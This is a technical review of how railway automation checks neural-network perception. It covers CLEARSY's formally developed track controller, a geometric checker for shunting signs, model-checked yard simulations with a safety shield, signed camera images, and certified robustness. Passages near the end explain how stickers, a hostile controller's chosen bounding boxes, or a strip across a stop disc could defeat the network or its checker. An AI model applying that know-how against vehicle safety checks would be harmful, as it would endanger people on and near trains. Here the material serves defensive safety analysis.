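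The proofs are only as reliable as the prover. CLEARSY's *Formal Methods for Safety Critical Systems* (2024) reports that Atelier B's main prover has about 2,600 rules. A second prover can demonstrate 80% of them, and the remaining 500 or so need some other justification. Atelier B can also pass proof obligations to outside provers, including Z3, the tool that Roßbach and Leuschel name, so Z3 could fit into a B development.

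### A network that proposes a path

CLEARSY has used the B method on a closely related problem. In *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025), a neural network predicts the path of the track ahead from a camera image. A separate checker, which Lecomte calls the safety controller, tests that path against physical and geometric constraints.

CLEARSY carried out the study for the International Union of Railways (UIC), whose freight, operations and safety director presented the design at a congress in Beijing. As Henon (2025) describes it in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, the train has two front cameras. The network receives the image from one of them and marks the path. The safety controller then works in three steps:

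1. It looks for rails along the left and right edges of the proposed path, using edge detection on the image from the other camera.
2. It tests the geometry. The rails must be parallel, even in a curve, and 1,435 millimetres apart, and the turns and slopes must be ones that a railway can have.
3. It calculates how far the verified path extends and reports this as the free distance. If there is no valid path, it reports zero, which tells the train to stop.

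If one camera slips out of position, the path from its image no longer matches the rails in the other camera's image, so using two cameras guards against this fault. The sign checker cannot detect the fault because it tests the same image that the network saw.

The network is a U-Net, which labels each pixel of an image. CLEARSY trained it on 650 pictures from a train simulator game, and it reached about 90% accuracy. That is poor for a railway, but CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) bases the safety argument only on the controller.

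### What the safety controller has to guarantee

The main safety property, P1, is that the reported distance must always be lower than the real free distance, so that the train stops before the first obstacle. Henon breaks it down into four further properties:

- P2: a path that the controller accepts really is free track.
- P2th: the formulas for the distance are correct.
- P2code: the controller implements the formulas without bugs.
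- P2hard: the controller runs on hardware that protects it from memory faults and faulty compilation.

The formulas rest on simple perspective. If the camera's focal length is f pixels and the rails appear p pixels apart, their distance in metres is

z = 1.435 · f / p

With an illustrative focal length of 2,000 pixels, rails that appear 20 pixels apart are 143.5 metres away. If the true spacing is 21 pixels and the controller measures 20, the real distance is only 136.7 metres and P1 fails. The controller would have to subtract a margin for the largest possible measuring error, and the margin grows with distance. Henon acknowledges that the prototype's distance accuracy is poor because its cameras have no zoom.

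The B method suits P2code, which corresponds to REQ, but P2 is a claim about the world. Henon supports P2 by asserting that nothing except a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart in front of the train. The listed checks do not establish this, because something can stand between the rails without hiding them. For example, a person 1.1 metres tall and 50 centimetres wide could be crouching midway between the rails, 50 metres ahead of a central camera mounted 2.5 metres up. The strip of ground hidden behind the person would end 89 metres from the camera, where it would be 89 centimetres wide. Both rails would stay in full view, so a controller that checked only the rails would report the track as free well beyond the person. The network might leave the person out of its path, but the safety argument is supposed to hold whatever the network does. Unless the controller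 makes further checks, P2 is false even if P2code has been proved.

The sources explain how the design works more clearly than how much CLEARSY has proved. Lecomte's abstract describes ongoing work on a proof of concept, with a controller developed in B, and states that it does not address the full certification process. Lecomte and Germain later call the controller "formally verified". Neither description names the properties proved. Development in B consists largely of proving code against its specification, so the proofs probably concern P2code. The contents list of the conference volume, *Formal Methods* (ter Beek and Teixeira, 2026), has separate entries for a functional and a safety-critical implementation of the controller, and a proof about one would not automatically cover the other. The work was still current in May 2026, when CLEARSY (2026) announced a presentation of it at a research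 meeting in Japan.

### Hardware that distrusts its own compiler

In the abstract, Lecomte describes the target hardware only as a safety-grade computing platform. CLEARSY makes such a platform, which Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) describe in *The CLEARSY Safety Platform*. The platform addresses a gap that any proof of REQ would leave, since a proof about source code does not cover the compiler or the chip.

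The platform turns one proved B model into two different machine-code programs. CLEARSY's own compiler produces one directly. For the other, Atelier B generates C code and GCC compiles it. Each of the board's two microcontrollers runs both programs. Each microcontroller compares the variables of its two programs in every cycle, and the two microcontrollers compare their variables with each other at least every 50 milliseconds. If anything differs, the board switches off its outputs and does nothing until someone resets it.

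CLEARSY does not need a proved compiler because its safety argument relies on two independently built tools not producing the same error at the same moment. None of the tools in the chain has a correctness proof. Lecomte and colleagues say that some have been "certified by usage" since 1998, which is close to Roßbach and Leuschel's "proven-in-use", but that the newest have no such history. The sign checker has no second implementation of findContours to compare with the first. Four copies would not catch an error in the specification either, because all of them would give the same wrong answer.

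Moving the sign checker to this platform would mean rewriting it. In the 2020 version, safety variables can only be unsigned whole numbers of 8, 16 or 32 bits. Condition 1 is easy to convert by multiplying out the percentages:

4 · A(c₁) ≤ 5 · A(c₂) ≤ 6 · A(c₁)

But a 16-bit number cannot exceed 65,535, and the platform's arithmetic wraps round to zero beyond that. For two equal pieces of 12,730 pixels, just under the presumed upper size limit, the middle term is 63,650. The right-hand term should be 76,380 but wraps round to 10,844, so the checker rejects a valid sign. Using 32-bit numbers would fix this. Testing might miss the error if few discs filled their boxes, but an attempt to prove that the code satisfies condition 1 would fail at once.

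The 2020 boards are also slow, at roughly 50 million instructions a second, and the starter kits have only on-off inputs and outputs. A camera-based controller would need a more capable version, so Lecomte may be targeting different hardware.

### Rails and rulebooks

CLEARSY's controller and the sign checker both test simple geometry in an image, but the controller's geometry rests on physical facts rather than a rulebook. Rails are 1,435 millimetres apart because the train's wheels are, so a pair of lines with a different spacing is not a track this train can use. The spacing also provides a scale for measuring distance. P1 compares one distance with another, so engineers can work out which physical facts would make it true. The case of the person between the rails shows that one of these facts is missing, and a further sensor or check might supply it.

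A bar at 45 degrees lifts a prohibition only because the German signal rules define it that way, and no measurement of the disc can confirm that meaning.

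## Missed signs and the behaviour of the whole train

If the network overlooks a stop sign, it sends no certificate, so even a fully proved checker has nothing to reject. The locomotive can detect the omission only if another source, such as a map of the yard's signals, shows a sign there. The Düsseldorf group built a map-based rule into a formal model of a yard, connected the real network and checker to the model, and counted how often the simulated train got into danger. When they added the checker to the map-based rule, the number of dangerous runs rose from 86 to 185 out of 500.

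### What a map adds

Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues proposed the map in a chapter of *Reliability, Safety, and Security of Railway Systems* (Milius, Collart-Dutilleul and Lecomte, 2023). They point out that vandalism, as well as a network error, can leave a sign unreported. With a map of the signals, the steering system can go into a safe mode when the network reports no signal where there should be one. Without a map, they would accept that the network makes mistakes and estimate how often those mistakes cause accidents.

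If the network misses a signal and the steering system has no map, the missed signal looks the same as empty track, and the train drives on. A map of signal locations lets the steering system detect that the network has missed a signal, so it stops the train. The steering system can also use the map to ignore false positives, which are reports of signals where none stand.

The map does not expose an Sh0 (stop) that the network reads as an Sh1, because a signal does stand at that place.

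A real locomotive must also measure its own position, whereas the model in the simulation always has the exact value. According to Leuschel and colleagues, KI-LOK's other case study was a system that works out the train's movement and position from camera images. If the map relied on such a system, the trusted base would include another unproved perception component.

### A formal model of the yard

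The group wrote its model in B, the language that CLEARSY uses to develop proved software. Here it describes a whole system, and nobody generates code from it. The model has four main parts:

- The environment contains the tracks, points, signals, derailers, obstacles and the train, along with events such as a signal changing.
- The perception part contains only what the network reports. Its events include detecting a signal correctly and detecting a wrong one.
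- The steering part calculates from these reports how far the train may move.
- The movement part moves the train, but never further than the steering part allows.

A final layer adds the details of the yard from the case study. The locomotive has to drive from track 347 to a wagon on track 855, passing a signal, a set of points and a derailer.

This formal model has to allow dangerous states, which such models normally rule out, because the group wanted to study the accidents that follow when the network is wrong. The safety requirement is therefore that if the perception system recognises points, stop signals, derailers and obstacles correctly, the train must not derail, enter a blocked section or hit anything.

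The group expressed this in temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time:

G(train moves forward ⇒ Y(steering decision is up to date and all detections are correct)) ⇒ G(train is not in danger)

G means "at every step" and Y means "at the previous step". The formula means that the train is never in danger if correct perception and an up-to-date decision come before every forward movement. If the network misses even one sign during a run, the condition on the left is false, so the formula is true even if the train is in danger and gives no guarantee for that run. The group calls these assumptions very strict and says an AI system probably could not meet them.

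They also replayed 24 versions of the journey, one without errors and 23 in which the network missed or misread signs or objects. The train derailed when the network missed both the stop signal and the position of moving points. When it missed the position but saw the signal, there was no danger, because in this yard a stop signal always protects points while they move.

### Why the full model was too large

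The group tested the formula with model checking, in which a program checks every state the system can reach. Their own tool, ProB, does this for B models. The number of states grows quickly because the choices multiply. In the full model, the train can move up to 200 distances from each position, and brake shoes, the wedges that stop wagons from rolling, can lie anywhere on the track.

The group therefore checked reduced models, which leave out brake shoes and border signs. In these models, the train only moves forward, always by the same distance, and is given the locations of the signals and points. Each model in the table allows the same errors as the models above it, plus one more.

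| Perception errors allowed | States | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked signals and points | 269,153 | 6.8 minutes | 1.3 GB |
| Misread signals | 480,409 | 12.3 minutes | 2.6 GB |
| Misread points | 807,001 | 23.4 minutes | 4.8 GB |
| A wrong idea of the track ahead, caused by misread points | over 16.7 million | over 530 minutes | over 80 GB |

The formula held in the three smaller models. Leuschel and colleagues stopped checking the fourth at a memory limit of 80 GB. By then, one extra detail had multiplied the number of states by more than 20. They did not check the full model, and they conclude that it could not realistically be checked with model checking.

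The results also apply to only one yard. A mathematical proof could cover every layout that meets certain conditions, but the group had not designed the model for proof and would have to rewrite it.

### From invented error rates to the real network

The group could not check the full model, so they simulated it. They had no measured error rates for the network in 2023 and assumed some instead, acknowledging that these were artificial and might not be realistic. Within 20 units of a signal, the simulated network read it correctly 99.9% of the time, overlooked it 0.09% of the time and misread it 0.01% of the time. A statistical test then accepted the hypothesis that at least 99.9% of journeys were safe, the group's provisional standard for doing better than a human driver. This is weak support for the real system, because the result depends on the assumed rates.

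In 2024, Gruteser and colleagues replaced the invented rates with the real network. Each step of their simulation works as follows:

1. A program reads the train's position and the state of the signals from the model. It then picks a random picture that matches them from videos of the case-study track. A signal becomes visible when the train is less than 10 units away.
2. The YOLOv8 network examines the picture. In some settings, the checker then accepts or rejects what the network found.
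3. A remaining detection triggers an event in the model, which records a correct signal, a wrong stop signal or a wrong permission signal. If there is no detection, nothing happens.
4. With a probability of 25%, something in the yard changes, such as a signal. Otherwise, the train moves forward and the steering system updates the distance it may travel.

A run ends when the train gets into danger, arrives at a stop signal or reaches the end of the route.

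The map-based rule in this experiment is a safety shield, a layer of rules that blocks unsafe movements. It allows detections only at known signal positions. If the network reports no signal at one of these positions, the shield disables movement so that the train stops in front of the signal. ProB runs the shield as part of the model. The group and Thales had already run a formal B model in real time in demonstrations of a European train control concept, one of them with real trains.

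### Six settings, 500 runs each

Gruteser and colleagues tried every combination of shield and checker. They also tried a variant in which stop signs bypass the checker, so it cannot wrongly reject them.

| Shield | Checker | Distance | Safe runs | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 6.4 (0.0%) | 100% | 500 | none given |
| No | On, except for stop signs | 6.1 (0.0%) | 100% | 500 | none given |
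| No | On | 221.2 (63.2%) | 63.2% | 0 | 2,335 |
| Yes | Off | 247.8 (82.4%) | 82.8% | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Yes | On, except for stop signs | 247.0 (80.4%) | 80.4% | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Yes | On | 216.8 (63.0%) | 63.0% | 0 | 2,094 |

The detection counts are totals over all 500 runs. The paper does not explain the percentages in brackets. They may be the share of runs in which the train safely reached the end of the route, since they are zero where the train stopped almost immediately and are otherwise close to the share of safe runs.

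With neither the checker nor the shield, every run was safe because the network soon reported a stop sign that was not there and the train halted, ending the run. Exempting stop signs from the checker made no difference without the shield, because the false stop signs still got through.

The checker alone rejected all the false stop signs, and the train travelled 221.2 units. But the train now reached real signals, and 184 of the 500 runs ended in danger. The shield also got the train moving, because most of the false stop signs appeared where the map had no signal. The train travelled further with the shield than with the checker, and only 86 runs ended in danger.

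A dangerous situation ends the run, so distance and safety are not independent in this table. They can be combined by dividing the total distance by the number of dangerous runs. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the train travelled about 1,440 units per dangerous situation with the shield alone, 1,260 when stop signs bypassed the checker, 600 with the checker alone and 590 with both. The two settings that were "100% safe" each covered only about 3,000 units across all 500 runs, without reaching a signal.

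### Why the checker made the shield less safe

Gruteser and colleagues had not expected the combination to do worse than the shield alone. They inspected individual runs and found a sequence that led to danger:

1. The train approaches a known signal, which shows permission to proceed. The network reports it correctly and the checker accepts the report.
2. The shield requires a detection at this position. It now has one, so it lets the train move.
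3. Before the train reaches the signal, the signal changes back to stop.
4. The network correctly reports the stop sign, but the checker wrongly rejects it.
5. The steering system receives no new report and still relies on the earlier permission. The shield does not intervene, and the train passes the stop sign.

Without the checker, the correct report in step 4 would have reached the steering system and the train would have stopped. The shield guards against unread signals, but in this sequence the signal has been read and the reading is out of date.

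The same can happen without a checker if the network overlooks the change. This probably explains some of the 86 dangerous runs with the shield alone, though the paper does not break them down. Gruteser and colleagues attribute the remaining danger to an imperfect network and to missed signals that the shield cannot catch.

The counts of correct detections suggest that most of the checker's rejections were stop signs. With the shield on, the total fell only from 9,155 to 8,929 when the checker tested everything except stop signs, but it fell to 2,094 when the checker tested stop signs as well. Allowing for the shorter runs, that is about 74% fewer than with the shield alone. In the tests on artificial images, the checker had rejected at most 19%.

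The 74% is not an exact rejection rate, because the number of pictures that showed a signal may have differed between settings. But it suggests that the checker performed poorly on stop signs in these videos, as Gruteser and colleagues noticed in particular scenes. The results were different in an early trial on the group's own collection of sign pictures, described in the chapter in Milius and colleagues. There the checker rejected 17% of correctly detected Sh0 signs and 39% of Sh1 signs, which the group blamed on the small size of many of the signs.

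In the final report on KI-LOK, Leuschel and colleagues describe the combination more favourably. They write that the shield reduces the effect of false rejections, because the train can stop in front of a known signal that it has not recognised. The mechanism is real, but adding the shield to the checker did not increase the share of safe runs, which went from 63.2% to 63.0%. The shield should save at least the runs in which the checker rejected a stop sign from the start. Perhaps there were few of these, and most of the danger came from signals that changed back to stop, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell.

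### When rejecting a detection is unsafe

The effect of a rejection depends on what the train does when it has no report. In the simulation without the shield, the train drives on, whereas with the shield it halts at any known signal it has not yet read.

| Rejected report | If the train drives on | If the train halts at an unread signal |
|---|---|---|
| A real stop sign | It passes the sign: danger | It halts, as it should |
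| A stop sign where no signal stands | It avoids a needless halt | No change, as the shield ignores the report anyway |
| A real proceed sign | It drives on, as permitted | It waits needlessly: delay |
| A stop sign misread as a proceed sign | It passes the sign: danger | It halts: danger averted |

The checker is mainly meant to catch false proceed signs, as in the last row. If the train drives on by default, catching one doesn't help, because the train passes the stop sign with or without the false permission. The checker can prevent this accident only if the train needs a report before it may pass. Even with the shield, a signal that changes back to stop puts the train in the middle column again, because the earlier report still counts.

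Jackson and colleagues' cars and CLEARSY's track controller avoid this problem, because in both designs the vehicle stops when acceptable evidence is missing.

The table also supports letting stop signs bypass the checker when there is a shield. Rejecting a real stop sign never helps and can do harm, and the shield already deals with false ones away from known signals. A false stop sign at a known signal would still get through and delay the train. In the experiment, this variant was safe in 80.4% of runs, compared with 63.0% for the full checker.

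This variant was no better than the shield alone, however, probably because the checker had few false detections to reject. The full checker rejected every false detection. If it was equally reliable in this variant, all 20,993 remaining false detections were stop signs. In that case, the network must have reported few false proceed signs, because the shield alone let through a similar number of false detections, 20,611. A network that often mistook Sh0 for Sh1 would be a fairer test of the checker in this role.

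Gruteser and colleagues say that the shield needs to protect better against missed signals, but they do not propose a specific rule. One possibility is to let permission expire, so that the train needs a newly accepted proceed sign before each movement towards the signal. The train would then halt after a rejected stop sign because it would have no permission to continue.

With the present checker, halting after every rejected report would slow the train considerably. Suppose the train takes five steps to reach a signal, the network always reads the signal correctly, and the checker rejects 19% of its reports at random. The chance of five acceptances in a row is 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35, so the train would halt at least once before about two in three proceed signs. It could start again after the next acceptance, but the yard's operator would not welcome such frequent stops.

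### Which differences are meaningful

Chance affects the result of any 500 runs. If a share p of n independent runs is safe, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The paper gives no margins of error, but they are easy to calculate. For the shield alone, the standard error is √(0.828 × 0.172 / 500) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice as large, so the true share probably lies between 79.5% and 86.1%. The standard error of the difference between two settings is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

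| Comparison of safe runs | Difference | 95% margin | More than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield alone and shield with full checker | 19.8 points | ±5.4 | Yes |
| Shield with stop signs exempt and shield with full checker | 17.4 points | ±5.5 | Yes |
| Shield alone and shield with stop signs exempt | 2.4 points | ±4.8 | Cannot tell |
| Checker alone and checker with shield | 0.2 points | ±6.0 | Cannot tell |

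There is therefore strong evidence that the full checker did harm in this simulation. The exemption for stop signs may have made the shield slightly worse or better. The shield may also have helped the checker a little, but probably not by much more than 6 points.

The best moving train has an accident rate of 17.2%, which is 172 times the group's provisional standard of one accident in 1,000 journeys. Showing with 95% confidence that a better system met the standard would take about 3,000 runs without an accident.

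These margins cover only random variation within the simulation. All the runs used pictures from the same videos, so a stop sign that the checker could not read in one run was just as unreadable in the others. Thousands more runs with the same pictures would shrink the margins but would not show how well the system would work in another yard.

### How realistic the simulation is

Gruteser and colleagues stress that they have not yet simulated real train journeys. Each picture matches the state of the model, but consecutive pictures need not come from the same approach to the signal. On a real journey, a shadow that defeats the checker in one picture will probably still be there in the next. In the simulation, the next picture may show the signal in better light, so the train gets a new chance to read it and looks safer than a real one.

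The frequent changes in the simulated yard have the opposite effect. If the train needs five steps to reach a signal, the chance that something changes in the meantime is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. Only some of these changes affect that signal, but real signals probably change back to stop in front of an approaching train much less often than simulated ones, so the dangerous sequence above may be rarer in a real yard. The simulation is better evidence that the sequence can happen than of how often it would.

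The network also does not supply the distance to a signal, so the model places every detection at the same fixed distance ahead of the train. A real system would have to estimate the distance, and if the estimate were wrong, it could assign a report to the wrong signal or to none.

The researchers had looked for something more realistic. An ordinary video does not change when the model stops the train or changes a signal. They had some success with a commercial train simulator, but it was awkward to combine with a model that moves in separate steps, and every run would have needed a new copy. Car researchers can use established tools such as CARLA, but comparable railway tools are still rare. Leuschel and colleagues suggest using images from a simulation environment developed by their project partner Fraunhofer FOKUS.

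The train experiment extends the group's earlier work on cars, which had already linked a B model to a real AI. *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the same group, describes how the model served as a shield for an AI that drives on a simulated motorway. Adding Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an established set of rules for autonomous driving, made the driving safer. That shield blocks unsafe choices by the AI, such as dangerous manoeuvres. The train's shield has the harder task of detecting a signal change that the perception system has not reported.

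## Altered signs, altered images and proofs of robustness

Accidental errors put the simulated train in danger. Someone could also cause such errors on purpose by taking over the controller, tampering with images on their way from the camera, or altering the sign. Digital signatures protect the images and limit what a compromised controller can do. They don't help against an altered sign, because the camera takes and signs a genuine picture of it.

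### Signed images and hostile controllers

Jackson and colleagues tested their lane-line checker against sabotage. At startup, the sensor creates two matching keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one directly to the checker. It then picks a random dashcam image in place of a live camera view, adds the time and signs both with its private key. The controller can read the signed image, but changing the picture or the time invalidates the signature.

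The checker tests the signature with the public key. It also requires the image to be newer than any it has received before and at most 0.8 seconds old. It examines the lane lines only after these tests pass. If any test fails, it signals the actuators to stop.

The researchers wrote four simple hostile controllers, one for each row of the table, and the lane-line checker detected all of them. The last column is inferred from the sign checker's published design.

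| What the controller does | Lane-line checker | Sign checker |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a wrong answer | Finds no matching paint: stop | Refuses it if the outlines don't fit the class |
| Alters the image or its timestamp | The signature doesn't match: stop | Has no signature to test |
| Sends an old image | The timestamp is too old: stop | Has no timestamp to test |
| Sends nothing | Orders a stop after 0.8 seconds | Has nothing to test, so the train drives on unless a map shows that a sign is missing |

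Four simple programs provide little evidence of how the system would handle a skilled attacker. The researchers also isolated the components but report no test of that protection. All the components shared one computer's clock. On a locomotive, the camera and the checker might have separate clocks, which would have to agree to well within 0.8 seconds, the time a locomotive takes to travel 5.6 metres at 25 km/h.

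Roßbach and Leuschel describe no signature or timestamp for the sign prototype, so its checker cannot verify the source or age of the images it receives. Even without an attacker, if a software fault made the controller resend an old picture of an Sh1, the checker would accept it after the signal had changed back to stop.

Signing the images would probably be fast enough. Jackson and colleagues timed several signing methods for LiDAR data, although they had not built signing into their prototype. Signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret key shared by the sensor and checker, and 506 milliseconds with RSA, a common public-key method. A camera image needs only one signature, but it would cover the whole image, so the checker would have to do the cropping itself.

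A hostile controller could still choose the bounding box. By the published formulas, a stop disc in a box 2.8 times as wide as it is tall can pass as a Wn7. A network built to find signs would hardly ever draw such a box, but a hostile controller could draw it on purpose, or try thousands of boxes until some pair of pale shapes passed, and the signature would be valid every time. The low rate of false acceptances in the tests does not measure this risk, because those errors came from a network built to find signs. Jackson and colleagues want a certificate that even a malicious controller cannot forge, and the sign certificate falls well short of that.

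### Stickers and imitation signs

A neural network calculates a score for each class from all the pixels in an image. Someone with a copy of the network can work out whether making each pixel slightly brighter raises or lowers the score of a chosen wrong class, and then shift every pixel in the direction that raises it. Each shift may be too small to see, but together they can change the network's answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. An adversarial patch concentrates larger changes in a small area, so that someone can print it and stick it on an object.

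Such stickers work on real signs. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars on an American 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They photographed it from four distances between 76 centimetres and 4.6 metres and showed each picture to four networks. The networks were right in 6 of the 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 after the researchers trained them with a method meant to make them more robust. The test covered only one sign, seen from close by. The researchers designed the bars using other networks, so an attacker may not need a copy of the one on the vehicle.

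The sign checker can catch a pattern that fools the network. Suppose a sticker makes the network read an Sh0 as an Sh1. The white pieces of the disc still lie at the wrong angle for an Sh1, so the checker rejects the certificate. To meet the six conditions, the attacker would have to change the shapes the checker measures, which in practice means repainting the bar at a different angle.

Making the checker refuse a real stop sign is much easier. A narrow white strip across the black bar would join the two white pieces into one region, leaving no pair to measure. A dark sticker at the edge of one piece would also work if it covered more than 20% of that piece. With the proportions of the earlier example, this is 1,533 pixels, or 7.6% of the disc. The network might still read the sign correctly, as a person would, but the steering system would receive no stop sign. The attacker would need no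 knowledge of neural networks, and dirt could have the same effect.

If someone hangs a well-made imitation of an Sh1 disc beside the track, it passes both tests: the network classifies it as Sh1, and its outlines meet the conditions. Jackson and colleagues detected their imitation lane line only by adding LiDAR. For signs, a map could help detect an imitation where no signal should stand, but not one that replaces a disc at a known position.

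Roßbach and Leuschel tested only random degradation, such as 5% and 7.5% noise, and report no deliberate attack on the checker. Random changes are a poor test of resistance to attack because they rarely hit the most harmful combination of pixels. An adversarial patch covering 2.4% of the pixels can do serious damage because the attacker chooses its content.

### Proving that an answer is stable

Research on adversarial examples uses the word "certified" in a different sense. A certified classifier comes with a proof that its answer for a particular image stays the same as long as the image changes by less than a stated amount. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a review by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, define such a guarantee as a number c for which

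‖δ‖ < c ⇒ f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ

Here x is the image, f(x) is the class the network assigns to it, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The size can be the largest change to any pixel value, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By the second measure, a change of size 0.5 to a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, could alter one value by 0.5 or all 3,072 values by 0.009 each.

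If the answer is stable within a distance c of the image the camera delivered, an attacker who changed the original by less than c cannot have changed the answer, because the original also lies within that distance.

One way to guarantee robustness is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose no score can change by more than K‖δ‖. The leading score can then fall by at most that amount, and any other score can rise by at most that amount. If the leading score is m above the next highest, the class cannot change while ‖δ‖ is below m/(2K). A network with this limit built in is called a Lipschitz network.

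### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. Instead of classifying the image once, it adds random noise to many copies, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the smoothed classifier as

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest

where each value of the noise ε comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can change only by a limited amount.

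*Position* (2025), a paper which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the resulting radius:

r = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is a lower limit on the winner's share of the vote, p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, shares of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.64, while 60% and 40% give only 0.13. Because the shares come from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. It covers the majority vote but not individual runs of the network.

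The vote usually takes tens of thousands of runs per image, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). At 2 milliseconds a run, the speed of the smallest YOLO network in the sign tests, 10,000 runs take 20 seconds, during which a locomotive at 25 km/h travels 139 metres. The paper's method replaces most of the sampling with calculation and was up to 494 times as fast on small computers of the kind a vehicle might carry. That speedup would cut the 20 seconds to about 0.04 seconds.

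Randomized smoothing works for very large networks, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that it was designed for classification. A detector such as YOLO also returns bounding boxes, and a majority vote is harder to define over boxes than over class labels.

### Bounding the outputs

Verification tools analyze the network's internals to calculate how much its scores can change. For example, a toy network might have two input pixels, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, each of which can change by up to 0.1. Its score for "stop" is 2a − b, and its score for "proceed" is a + b.

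- The "stop" score lies between 1.1 and 1.7.
- The "proceed" score lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

The ranges overlap, so they do not prove that "stop" always wins. But the two scores depend on the same pixels and can't reach their worst values at the same time. Their difference, a − 2b, is always between 0.1 and 0.7, so "stop" always wins.

Real tools carry such formulas through every layer of the network. When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tools split it into smaller cases and try again. The number of cases can grow enormously. Manino, Farias and colleagues write in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) that networks with more than a few million neurons remain hard to verify.

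They also point out that these proofs usually concern an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. A computer rounds after every step, and the rounding errors are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs. Manino and colleagues therefore gave eight general-purpose program verifiers 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of them and a wrong one for 3%. So a proof about a network, like a proof about the sign checker, doesn't cover the running program, and extending it to the program is harder for a network because the program is so much larger.

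### Results on road signs

The available measurements come from road signs. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend robustness proofs for railways but report no results on railway signals.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how current tools performed on three networks that classify German road signs. The networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, most or all of them restricted to +1 or −1. The most accurate network classifies 96% of its German test images correctly. The organisers tested three images per network at five sizes of change, for a total of 45 cases, and allowed at most eight minutes for each. The best tool found a harmful change in 36 cases and proved stability in none, and nine remained unresolved.

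In those 36 cases, the tool correctly showed that the networks were unstable. A network can therefore be accurate on ordinary test images and still misclassify images close to most of those examined.

Training for robustness helps, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The competition also included some of the best networks of this type, trained on small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the original images correctly, and for 66.0% it was both correct and provably stable when every pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, another network of the same design reached 57.2% and 35.5%.

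Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, studied stickers instead of faint changes across the whole image. Their attacker can put anything into one square covering 2.4% of the picture. They used an existing defence, PatchCleanser, which hides parts of the image behind square masks in 36 positions, arranged so that at least one mask completely covers the sticker wherever it is. The defence certifies a test image if the network classifies it correctly with each mask and each pair of masks applied, 666 combinations in total.

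Suppose an image has passed this test and someone then adds a sticker. If one mask covers the sticker, the network gives the right answer wherever the second mask is placed. A mask that leaves the sticker visible may produce a wrong answer, but adding the covering mask changes the answer to the right one, and this disagreement reveals the error. The defence therefore always ends with the correct class.

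With an ordinary network, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of 2,000 test images as robust to stickers. A mask over the centre of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. After they trained the network on masked images, the certified share rose to 60.0%, while accuracy on clean images with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. They tested only digital stickers and trained each network once.

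Shunting discs may suit this defence better than speed limit signs do. The bar runs across the whole disc, so a mask over the centre leaves both ends visible. This would need testing, particularly on small and blurred discs.

### Stable and wrong

An answer can meet the definition of stable and still be wrong. Suppose the network reads a clean picture of an Sh0 as an Sh1, and a tool proves that no change below a certain size alters this answer. The proof is valid, and it means the network also misreads every picture that differs from the original by less than that size. Researchers avoid this problem in their statistics by counting only test images that the network classifies correctly, but a locomotive has no correct label to compare with.

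The sign checker tests the class itself and would refuse this Sh1, but its verdict is not guaranteed to hold for similar images. It requires the smaller piece of a stop sign to have at least 80% of the area of the larger. If the pieces of a real stop sign measure 7,667 and 6,200 pixels, they pass this test, but if the smaller piece loses 67 pixels, about 0.2% of the crop, the checker refuses the sign.

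Some stability might be provable for the checker too, because it is much simpler than a network. With a fixed brightness threshold, a change of at most 5 steps can push only pixels within 5 steps of the threshold across it. The checker could treat those pixels as uncertain and calculate the smallest and largest area that each piece could have. It would also have to calculate ranges for the angles and allow for uncertain pixels joining two regions, so this would add code to the trusted base.

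### Combining the two

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest calculating a robustness guarantee for each prediction and switching to a fallback, such as a slower method or a person, when the guarantee is too weak. This could be combined with the geometric test, so that the locomotive acts on an Sh1 only if the outlines match and the network's answer is stable enough. An unstable Sh0 should still stop the locomotive, since discarding a stop sign is the more dangerous mistake.

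| Problem | Geometric test | Proof of stability | Map of signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network misreads a clean stop disc as an Sh1 | Usually catches it | No help | No help |
| A sticker makes the network misread the disc | Usually catches it | Rules it out for stickers up to a stated size | No help |
| A sticker makes the network overlook the disc | No help | Can rule it out for stickers up to a stated size | Catches it |
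| An imitation sign stands where there is no signal | No help | No help | Catches it |
| Someone replaces the disc at a known position | No help | No help | No help |

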